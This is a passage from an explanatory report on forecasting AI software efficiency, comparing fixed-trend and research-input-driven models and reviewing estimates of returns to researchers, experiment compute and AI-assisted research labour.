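A human workforce is unlikely to grow a thousandfold in a few years, so the ceiling matters most if AI systems start to supply labour. But the choice of functional form can also affect forecasts that assume only human researchers. In the example, experiment compute grows faster than the number of researchers, so researchers gradually become the scarce input. Under Cobb-Douglas, R keeps growing 50% a year. With ρ at −0.15, its growth rate falls to about 43% after ten years. With ρ at −1, it falls to about 26%, close to the growth rate of the workforce.

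### How money enters

Developers pay for researchers, experiments and the final training run out of the same budget:

budget = w × L + p × (C + T)

In this formula, w is the annual cost of a researcher, p is the price of a unit of compute and T is the physical compute used in the final training run. Spending on researchers and experiments raises S in later years, while spending on the final run raises T immediately. Effective compute is S × T, so both kinds of spending increase it.

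Suppose AI developers together spend $2 billion in the first year: $500 million on 500 researchers, $500 million on experiments and $1 billion on the final training run. The budget grows 50% a year and is always split in the same proportions. *GATE* puts the price of Nvidia's H100 chip at about $30,000, or roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over a year of use, excluding buildings, networking and electricity. Suppose also that each year researchers' pay rises 20% and the price of computation falls by a sixth.

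| | First year | Yearly growth | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $2 billion | 1.5× | $15 billion |
| Researchers | 500 | 1.25× | 1,500 |
| Experiment compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.8× | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Research input (first year = 1) | 1 | 1.5× | 7.6 |
| Software efficiency (r = 1) | 1 | 1.5× | 7.6 |
| Final training run (FLOP) | 10²⁷ | 1.8× | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 10²⁷ | 2.7× | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |

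The table assumes that S is already in its steady state. Research input grows at the same rate as the budget only because rising pay and the falling price of computation cancel out. If pay rose 50% a year instead, developers would spend more on salaries every year without adding any researchers. Erdil and colleagues note that economists often correct for rising pay by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. The corrected figure may still overstate the real input, since the last people hired may be less productive than the average.

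*GATE* uses dollars spent on software research directly as R, instead of separate figures for labour and experiments. This makes the model simpler, and users can lower λ if they think a shortage of people would limit what money can buy. But R rises by the same amount whether extra money hires more researchers or raises the pay of existing ones.

Forecasters can also let developers choose how to divide the budget. Under Cobb-Douglas, a developer gets the most research input by spending a fraction a of the research budget on salaries and the rest on experiments, which is why the example divides it equally. Moving money from the final training run into research makes the next run smaller but later ones more efficient. In the steady state, S is proportional to research spending raised to the power r, so the split that eventually gives the most effective compute puts r ÷ (1 + r) of the budget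 into research, or half when r = 1.

A single company would probably spend less than that on research, because it bears the full cost of its own experiments while competitors may learn from the results. An optional part of *GATE* models this underinvestment. A company that needs a strong model soon also has a reason to favour the final run, because the gains from research take time to build up.

Investment can also lower p, the price of computation. *GATE* divides AI investment among computing hardware, hardware research and software research, and gives hardware efficiency its own version of the research equation. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the technical documentation for Davidson's 2023 model, also has separate production functions for hardware and software research, each with capital, labour and effective compute as inputs. Software research brings benefits sooner because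 a better algorithm can run on every chip that developers already own, while a better chip design helps only those who buy the new chips.

Developers can't turn money into research immediately. A new chip factory takes around 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and bring into production, and *GATE* makes computing hardware disproportionately expensive when investment rises quickly. It has no similar delay for hiring because it does not count researchers separately. A forecaster could add one by making this year's workforce depend on an earlier year's budget. In the example, a constant one-year hiring lag would reduce research input by about 11% and put S about three months behind, without changing its long-run growth rate. The lag would matter more if budgets suddenly doubled, because at first developers would mostly compete for the same researchers and much of the extra salary budget could go into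 higher pay.

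## When do the two kinds of model agree, and when do they part?

As long as research input grows at a steady exponential rate, a fixed trend and an input-driven model in its steady state give the same forecast. In the earlier example, research input grows 50% a year and r = 1, so the computation needed for a given capability halves every 1.7 years. A forecaster who assumed a fixed 1.7-year halving time would draw the same curve. Measurements of software efficiency from such a period fit both models equally well, however precise they are.

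Data on research input may not show which model is right either. Suppose S and R both grew 50% a year. Research might explain all of the growth in S (r = 1) or none of it (r = 0), in which case software would have improved 50% a year regardless. Research could also explain half of it (r = 0.5), with a background trend of about 22% a year accounting for the rest. All three explanations fit the data perfectly, and their forecasts differ only if R stops growing 50% a year.

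### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters of other technologies faced this problem decades ago. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the unit cost of airplanes fell by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubled, and later researchers found the same pattern in many other products. This pattern is called Wright's law, or the experience curve. The main alternative is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year regardless of production, the equivalent of a fixed halving time.

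In 1979 the political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws are equivalent if production grows exponentially, as Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* recounts. Let y be unit cost and x cumulative production, with A and B constant:

y = B × e^(−mt)  and  x = A × e^(gt)

The second equation gives the time at which production reaches any level x, which is t = ln(x ÷ A) ÷ g. Substituting that into the first equation removes time altogether:

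y = constant × x^(−w), where w = m ÷ g

This is Wright's law, derived from two time trends. For example, the price of solar panels fell 12.1% a year while cumulative production grew 31.8% a year, both continuously compounded, so w is 0.38 and the price fell about 23% with each doubling of production.

Rearranged, Sahal's result is m = w × g, which has the same form as the steady-state formula for software, with w in place of r. The research equation is in fact a kind of experience curve. If λ = 1 and S starts at 1, integrating the equation gives:

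S^β = 1 + β × θ × (cumulative research since the base year)

Once cumulative research is large, S is roughly proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β, where 1/β equals r when λ is 1. This has the same form as an experience curve, with research in place of production, so the evidence on experience curves is relevant to choosing between the two kinds of AI model.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how much the choice matters in practice. They collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. They repeatedly fitted five competing laws to the data up to some past year, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 37,745 forecast errors across the five laws.

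Wright's law performed best, but Moore's law was close behind. Under every law, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Wright's and Moore's laws nearly tied because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, as Sahal's argument assumes.

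Nagy and colleagues stress that the laws are still different. If solar production suddenly began to grow faster, under Wright's law costs would also fall faster, while under Moore's law they would keep falling at the same rate. Their database did not contain enough technologies with non-exponential production growth to tell the laws apart.

Such cases are rare partly because adding up production over many years smooths out the fluctuations and leaves something very close to an exponential trend, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows. Cumulative research should behave the same way, so a developer's research budget could vary a good deal from year to year without much effect on the growth of S.

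### What wartime production adds

The Second World War provided a better test. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied American military production, which rose steeply and then fell. Ford's M-20 armoured car, for instance, went into production in May 1943 and reached 400 units a month by September, but output had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per vehicle fell throughout. The data included 152 monthly series on labour productivity, as well as the overall fall in unit cost for more than 500 products.

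Wartime demand also depended mainly on military needs rather than on price. In ordinary markets, a product sells more when it becomes cheaper, so lower costs can be the cause of higher production rather than its result. AI research has a similar problem, since rapid progress attracts investment.

Lafond and colleagues attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a time trend independent of it. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports roughly similar proportions. The effect of experience varied widely between products, and the data could not show whether experience lowered costs through practice on the production line or through accompanying research. Vehicles and munitions are also very different from AI software. Still, the result is a reason to take seriously mixed models in which progress comes partly from a developer's own effort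 and partly from elsewhere, such as advances in other industries.

### If research growth slows

Suppose research input grows 50% a year until a certain date and only 10% a year afterwards. In a fixed-trend model, the halving time stays at 1.7 years. In an input-driven model with r = 1, it lengthens towards 7.3 years. The transition follows from the research equation. With g₀ as the growth rate of S before the slowdown and g* as the new growth rate of research input, both continuously compounded, and S and R both set to 1 at the start of the slowdown:

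S^β = 1 + (g₀ ÷ g*) × (e^(β × g* × t) − 1)

Here g₀ is 0.405 and g* is 0.095. The table uses β = 1 and β = 0.3, the two ends of the range that METR assumes in its simpler timelines model. (λ equals β in both cases, which keeps r at 1. METR's own values for λ are all 0.8 or higher.)

| Years after the slowdown | S, fixed trend | S, input-driven, β = 1 | Halving time, β = 1 | S, input-driven, β = 0.3 | Halving time, β = 0.3 |
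|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 years | 1 | 1.7 years |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 years | 2.1 | 2.0 years |
| 5 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 years | 5.3 | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 58 | 7.8 | 5.1 years | 19 | 3.1 years |
| 20 | 3,300 | 25 | 6.4 years | 130 | 4.1 years |

A thousandfold gain in software efficiency takes 17 years under the fixed trend. In the input-driven model, it takes 57 years if β = 1 and 34 years if β = 0.3. Using the new halving time of 7.3 years from the first day would give 72 years, which overstates the delay because software progress slows gradually.

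The models differ little at first. After two years, S is 1.9 or 2.1 in the input-driven model and 2.3 under the fixed trend. Estimates of software efficiency are too imprecise to reliably show such a small gap, so a forecaster could keep using the old trend for a couple of years after research growth collapsed without seeing clear evidence against it.

A mixed model would give a milder slowdown. If half of software progress came from a background trend, as with the wartime products, the halving time would eventually lengthen to about 2.8 years instead of 7.3.

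### If research doubles once

Now suppose that research input doubles overnight, for example because a new tool makes every researcher and every experiment twice as productive, and then continues to grow 50% a year from its new level. The input-driven model predicts a much smaller effect than a fixed-trend model whose growth rate is doubled from then on, as shown here for r = 1 and β = 1.

| Years after the doubling | S without the doubling | S, research input doubled | S, trend doubled |
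|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 14 | 58 |
| 10 | 58 | 114 | 3,300 |

In the input-driven model, S grows twice as fast at first. But the faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, and after five years the growth rate is only about 7% higher than it would have been. S ends up only one doubling ahead. A doubling normally takes 1.7 years, so S reaches every later milestone about 1.7 years earlier. The thousandfold gain therefore takes 15.3 years instead of 17, whereas doubling the rate of a fixed trend cuts it to 8.5 years.

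With β = 0.3, the growth rate rises by only 23% at first but takes longer to return to normal. The thousandfold gain takes 15.6 years, and S still approaches one extra doubling in the long run.

Doubling the trend is correct only if λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning that improvements never become harder to find. With r = 1, research input would have to grow 125% a year instead of 50% to double the growth rate permanently. The timelines model for the 2025 scenario AI 2027 contained the same error, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) corrected.

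### A compute slowdown and the length of tasks AI can do

The same reasoning has been applied to METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolates this trend by calendar date, starting from 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 model, and reaches a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. The paper also warns that limits on compute will probably slow the trend somewhat, although more investment in algorithms could partly offset this.

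Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how large the slowdown could be. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that software efficiency follows the research equation with experiment compute as its only input. They also assume that experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate. In the steady state, this gives:

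growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

ε is the percentage increase in the time horizon from a 1% increase in training compute. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and r represents the better algorithms that come from more experiments. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. If r is about 1, half of that slowdown comes through software. A forecaster who allowed for slower growth in training runs but left algorithms on a fixed trend would miss that half.

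This result requires ε to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family were trained with nearly the same algorithms. A single value of ε fitted the data fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. Evidence from two families is limited, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive.

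For future compute, the forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending to 2030 and extends the 2029–2030 growth rate beyond that. On this path, compute grows at about its historical pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

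The results depend on several assumptions that could make the delays too long or too short:

- **Levelling off.** If ε falls as compute grows, as the largest models hinted, the delays become longer. In one version, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.
- **Human researchers.** Adding them to the model makes little difference. If compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.
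- **AI researchers.** The main model leaves out labour altogether, so AI systems cannot speed up research by doing more of the work. The delays could be much shorter if they can.
- **The starting trend.** AI Futures Project notes that time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. If that continued, AI systems would pass more milestones before compute slowed, and those milestones would be delayed less.

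### Will research inputs slow down?

The four-year delay in the one-month milestone depends on OpenAI's projections, but other forecasters also expect growth to slow around the end of the decade. METR's simpler timelines model assumes that the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. It also assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that yearly growth then falls from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058.

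If labour counts for a quarter of research input, which is within METR's range, research input grows under these assumptions by a factor of 2.4 a year until 2029, 1.7 a year in 2030 and 1.2 a year by 2058. With r = 1, the steady-state halving times would be 9 months, 15 months and 3.6 years. These figures leave out AI labour, which METR's model includes and which could offset much of the slowdown.

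AI Futures Project gives several reasons to expect slower growth, including limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. When it lowered its projections for compute and staff, its forecast for a superhuman coder moved about a year later. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer. Investors facing uncertain returns on hundreds of billions of dollars will also tend to build in stages, waiting for revenue from each before paying for the next.

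Chip sales have shown little sign of a slowdown so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, close to METR's assumption for the years before 2029. The projected slowdown is therefore a judgment about future limits, and its timing could easily be wrong by several years.

### The case for a fixed trend

This uncertainty is the best argument for keeping a fixed trend. An input-driven forecast of software efficiency is only as good as its forecast of research input. Suppose a forecaster expects the growth of research input to fall from 50% to 30% a year. With r = 1 and β = 1, they would predict that a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about 25 years. If growth instead stays at 50%, the gain takes 17 years, as the fixed trend would have predicted.

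Evidence from other technologies supports this concern. When Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 technologies, they gave Wright's law the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law. They concluded that when production keeps growing exponentially, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate. However, an earlier study by Alberth found experience curves far superior. Lafond and colleagues also cite research by Magee and colleagues on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though their patent output did not grow exponentially.

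A more detailed model can also fit the past too closely. Nagy and colleagues tested a law that combined time and cumulative production. It closely matched the data it was fitted to, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. An AI forecaster who tries to estimate λ, β and a background trend from a decade of smooth growth faces the same risk.

But a fixed trend also relies on a forecast that research will keep growing at about its past rate, which it cannot do indefinitely. After 20 years, a workforce that doubled every year would be a million times larger, and compute that grew 2.6-fold a year would be about 200 million times larger. Forecasters may not know when growth will slow, but they can be confident that it will slow within several decades.

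The right choice therefore depends partly on the length of the forecast. Over two or three years, the models usually give similar answers, and a fixed trend avoids several uncertain parameters. AI Futures Project suggests as a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. For longer forecasts, a forecaster can use a probability distribution for the growth of research input that includes both continued growth and a slowdown. The resulting range of dates will be wide. In the example, the thousandfold gain would take 17 to 57 years, even if r were known to be 1.

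A government considering limits on AI chips would need an input-driven model to estimate how much those limits would slow software progress, even over a short period.

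## What does the evidence say about returns to researchers and to experiment compute?

The quickest way to estimate r, the returns to software research, is to assume a steady state and divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input. The same method gives an r of 0.27 for American productivity, which grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew 5.15% a year.

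Erdil and colleagues recommend this shortcut only for rough calculations. It gives no separate values for λ and β, and it can mislead if S has not settled into steady growth. A full fit has three unknown constants (θ, λ and β), so the analyst needs to know S at four or more dates, and most areas of software have no such record.

### The best record comes from chess

The chess program Stockfish is an exception. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They calculated these from its playing strength, counting a gain of about 100 Elo rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try changes to the program.

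The best-fit values are λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. The shortcut divides efficiency growth of 55% a year by testing growth of 23% a year, which gives an r of 2.4. If the fitted value is right, the shortcut's estimate is almost three times the true value.

Stockfish also provides some direct evidence for an input-driven model. Erdil and colleagues fitted two models to the first 80% of the data, one in which testing affects progress and one in which it doesn't. The remaining data were about 16 times as likely under the model with testing. They call this a slight advantage and warn that causation could run the other way, since people may put more effort into a program that is already improving quickly. Because the model's input is tests rather than hours of work, an r of 0.83 describes the returns to running more experiments better than the returns to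 hiring more researchers.

Using American productivity data, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research input had no effect (λ = 0). Research input and productivity both grew so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β as three independent observations would. An analyst who assumes that λ is well above zero can estimate r fairly precisely, at about 0.25, but needs some other basis for that assumption.

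### Four fields with one observation each

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a period of 4 to 21 years. They measured research input by using OpenAlex, a database of academic work, to count the people who had published on each subject. A single observation can't determine three constants, so they started with very wide probability distributions and used the observation to narrow them. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

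| Field | Halving time | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 (0.3–6.0) | 1.0 (0.2–4.1) | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of practice needed) | 11 months | 1.5 (0.3–6.7) | 1.0 (0.2–3.9) | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 2 years | 2.1 (0.4–11.3) | 0.6 (0.1–2.9) | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.3 (0.2–5.8) | 1.3 (0.3–5.0) | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

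The intervals for r are much narrower than those for λ and β because the two growth rates mostly constrain the ratio λ/β. β is still poorly known, and so is the speed at which progress responds to a change in research, which depends on β.

The medians for λ are also suspicious because all four exceed 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, despite duplicated work. Economists have usually found much lower values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* collects several estimates, including 0.12 to 0.3 in Kortum's work on American patents and 0.20 to 0.85 in Porter and Stern's work on OECD countries. The software data probably contain little information about λ, since Erdil and colleagues' prior distribution already had a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.08 to 12.7.

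Some of the efficiency figures are rough too. The highest r in the table, for logical solvers, depends on a two-year halving time. Erdil and colleagues got that figure by taking a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and combining it with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

It is also hard to decide which authors to count as part of a field, because researchers who improve chess programs, for instance, may borrow ideas from people working on other games. A narrow count usually grows faster in a young field because it starts from a small base, and faster growth in research input lowers the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues had too little data to test which count was best.

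### Estimates for language models

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same method to language models, using the number of papers on natural language processing. Their central estimate of r was above 1 and higher than their estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning, although the intervals overlap a good deal. They point out that this count misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision.

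They therefore made a second estimate from the growth of OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. If ε is the percentage rise in research input from a 1% rise in experiment compute, then in a steady state:

r = growth of S ÷ [ε × growth of C + (1 − ε) × growth of L]

OpenAI's spending on compute, used here as a proxy for experiment compute, grew about 3.7-fold a year, and its staff grew about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill assumed that software efficiency grew threefold a year. In a competitive market, ε should equal compute's share of research spending, which they guessed was between 59% and 75%. With a share of 67%, the continuously compounded growth rates are about 1.1 for software efficiency and 1.15 for combined research inputs, so r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96.

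The guess about spending hardly affects this result, since r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 across the range. The growth of S matters much more, since the halving times of 5 to 14 months in Ho and colleagues' interval would put r from 1.4 down to 0.5. Research outside the company adds more uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would raise r.

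Davidson and Houlden assumed a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r in their 2025 model, with a median of 1.2. Their r counts doublings of labour alone, so the other estimates have to be multiplied by labour's share of research input, about a third, before they can be compared with it. The OpenAI estimate then becomes 0.32, which is below Davidson and Houlden's range, and the computer vision estimate becomes 0.48, which is near the bottom of it.

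A forecaster could still defend a median of 1.2, for example by giving labour a larger share. Ho and Whitfill also note that AI systems may become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and that greater intelligence could matter a lot for research. They have little data on how much it would matter, and none of the estimates above measures this effect.

### Can more staff make up for a shortage of experiments?

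Multiplying by labour's share assumes the Cobb-Douglas form, in which enough extra staff can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested how easily staff and experiments can replace each other. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff.

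Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a company minimises its costs, then:

ln(C ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ p) + constant

As before, w is the cost of a researcher and p is the price of compute. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute leads the company to use about 2% more compute per researcher. A σ of 1 is the Cobb-Douglas case, and a σ below 1 means that a shortage of either input limits research. (The ρ in the constant-elasticity formula equals 1 − 1/σ, so a negative ρ corresponds to a σ below 1.)

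Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model. The first uses raw compute as the input. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, which they calculate by dividing experiment compute by training compute. Each such experiment takes more compute as models grow.

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated σ (standard error) | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
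| Research input after a tenfold rise in staff | 4.6× | 1× |
| Research input after a hundredfold rise in staff | 35× | 1× |

The calculation in the lower two rows holds compute constant, gives labour and compute equal weight, and treats the σ estimate of −0.10 as zero, since σ can't be negative in the model. A large enough staff can make up for almost any shortage of compute if raw compute is the right measure, but if the right measure is near-frontier experiments, extra staff achieve nothing unless the number of those experiments also grows.

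A made-up example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and a company comes to use 100 times as much experiment compute per researcher. A tenfold fall in relative price has raised use a hundredfold, so σ is 2. Suppose also that the company's training runs grew 1,000-fold over the same period, so that a near-frontier experiment needs 1,000 times as much compute. Each such experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to pay, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. Measured in near-frontier experiments, a hundredfold rise in relative price has reduced use only tenfold, so σ is 0.5.

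Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. They have better data for the raw-compute version, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ. Instead, σ fell to about zero.

The data are weak for both versions. The staff numbers include operations and product teams, and many of the wages come from job postings and sites such as Glassdoor. A company's choices may also affect the prices it pays, or may reflect something else that changed at the same time.

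The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu could not observe experiment compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report by The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the regression for near-frontier experiments, which by itself would produce much of the close fit (R² of 0.98).

If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. If that number alone limits research input, research input has not grown either, and steady exponential growth in S would require a β of zero. Taken literally, the estimate that makes compute most important would therefore make an input-driven model behave like Cotra's, with software efficiency following a fixed trend until companies changed the share of compute they spend on experiments.

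### How much compute goes to experiments?

If OpenAI spends $3 on training compute for every $1 on experiment compute (The Information's ratio), and compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending (Ho and Whitfill's guess), then staff cost another 50 cents. The whole project would cost $4.50, or 1.5 times as much as training. That is below Cotra's older estimate of 2 to 10 times for billion-dollar runs.

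Experiments may take a smaller share than Cotra expected. But The Information's figure for training could also include trial runs that she would have counted as research, since the boundary between a large experiment and an early version of a product is unclear.

The trend in the share of compute spent on experiments matters more for estimating σ than the share's level. If developers used to spend a much larger share of their compute on experiments, as Cotra believed, the number of near-frontier experiments fell as their cost rose. Companies would then have responded to the higher cost more than Whitfill and Wu's data show, and the true σ would be higher than their estimate. A reliable yearly record of experiment compute at even one large company would help settle whether the share fell.

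*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute, training compute, human labour and the compute for running AI systems that assist with research as separate possible bottlenecks. Its evidence on experiment compute is the same limited evidence, cited from Whitfill and Wu and from Ho and Whitfill.

Small differences in σ can greatly change the predicted speed-up from AI labour. The research organisation Forethought calculates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold if ρ is −0.2 (a σ of 0.83). At the AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.15 (a σ of 0.87), the speed-up would be about 100-fold. Whitfill and Wu's data are far too imprecise to distinguish between these two values.

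*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar limit for the opposite case, in which compute is unlimited but people must still do some of the tasks. If AI systems can do 90% of the tasks, research capacity can reach at most 100 times that of the human staff when σ between tasks is 0.5, and at most 100,000 times when σ is 0.8.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

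The estimates of r also assume that S measures improvements in methods separately from the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without particular innovations.

In the first set of experiments, they changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as its way of representing word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. A modern Transformer was measured to be 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. An analyst who multiplies published improvements together could therefore greatly overestimate S.

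They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9 times to 29 times as the accuracy target became harder, but most later improvements to the Transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training runs in 2023. At that scale, the move to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, and the better balance between model size and training data gives another 3.7-fold. Innovations that work equally well at any scale add only 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

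These figures are extrapolations over several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change them substantially. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012–2023. Better data, which these experiments did not test, might explain part of the difference.

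If the result is broadly right, S can rise without any new research. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern design. The design's efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year because the training runs get bigger, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

In this example, training compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage over LSTMs is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.35. Doubling physical compute would then raise effective compute about 2.5-fold. If training runs stopped growing, this source of progress would stop immediately, no matter how many researchers kept working.

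An analyst who missed this could badly misjudge r. Suppose research input grows 50% a year and S, measured against LSTMs, grows 63% a year only because training runs get bigger. Dividing the log growth rates gives an r of 1.2, even though the researchers have discovered nothing new.

The choice of base year matters for the same reason. Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, and developers were already using Transformers by then, so a rate of progress that includes the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs is too fast for her purpose. That doesn't show that progress since 2020 has been slow, because Gundlach and colleagues left out innovations after 2023 and methods that improve a model's reasoning. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though it made the models more expensive to run.

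The experiments also offer some support for each of Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Researchers could have tested most of the improvements on small models with little compute, which supports the raw-compute version. But the move to Transformers was worth far more at large scale than a small test would have shown, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some useful methods might even reduce performance in small tests. Researchers may need experiments close to the frontier to find such improvements.

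### How precisely do forecasters need to know r?

For forecasts that include only human researchers, uncertainty about r does less damage than the wide intervals suggest. Suppose a forecaster estimates r by dividing the past growth of S by the past growth of research input, and then uses it to project future growth:

future growth of S = past growth of S × (future growth of R ÷ past growth of R)

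If research input grows half as fast as before, S eventually grows half as fast too, whether r is 0.5 or 3.5, because r cancels out of the ratio of the two growth rates. An error in measuring research input also cancels if it affects past and future growth in the same proportion. The forecaster still has to assume that research caused the past progress and that larger training runs did not.

The relative weights of staff and compute in research input affect the halving time when the two grow at different rates. Suppose OpenAI's compute growth fell to half the rate Ho and Whitfill estimate, while its staff growth stayed the same. Under Cobb-Douglas, the halving time would lengthen from 7.6 months to about 12 if compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, and to less than 10 if it accounts for one-third. The effect could be larger or smaller if the true elasticity of substitution, σ,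 differs from the Cobb-Douglas value of 1.

Past data can't easily show which of these is right, because companies expanded staff and compute at the same time. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each group makes. Even a small trial would separate the effects of compute and staff, although it might not show what happens at the scale of the largest models.

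The value of r matters much more once AI systems supply research labour. That labour could grow far faster than any human workforce has, while experiment compute grows little, so forecasters can no longer just scale the past trend up or down. Their forecasts depend on the returns to labour alone, for which the estimates here range from about 0.3 to 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

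## What changes when AI systems do part of the research?

If AI systems can do research work, the labour in the research equation no longer depends only on how many people developers hire. The simplest way to include AI is to multiply the number of researchers by an uplift, u:

L = u × number of researchers

If AI assistance lets every researcher do the work of two, u is 2 and the rest of the equation works as before. But u can grow much faster than any company can recruit researchers, and it rises with S because better algorithms produce better AI systems.

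### When AI does some of the tasks

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, and AI takes over the tasks that used to fill 25 of them, in negligible time and at negligible cost. The researcher now needs 75 hours and can finish 1.33 projects in the time that one used to take. If AI takes over a fraction f of the hours and nothing can replace the remaining work, the uplift is:

u = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

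Automating the last few tasks increases labour the most. Raising the automated share of tasks, f, from zero to 50% only doubles labour, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies labour by ten. In practice, using AI also takes up researchers' time. If AI replaces 50 of 100 hours of work but the researcher spends 25 hours checking the results, the uplift is 1.33 instead of 2.

Research also needs experiments, which extra labour does not supply. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, where a is labour's share of research input, AI research uplift (how much faster research goes than with the same staff working without AI) is:

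AI research uplift = u^(λ × a)

The table assumes that λ is 1 and that experiment compute stays the same.

| Share of researchers' work done by AI | Labour uplift | AI research uplift, a = 0.25 | AI research uplift, a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
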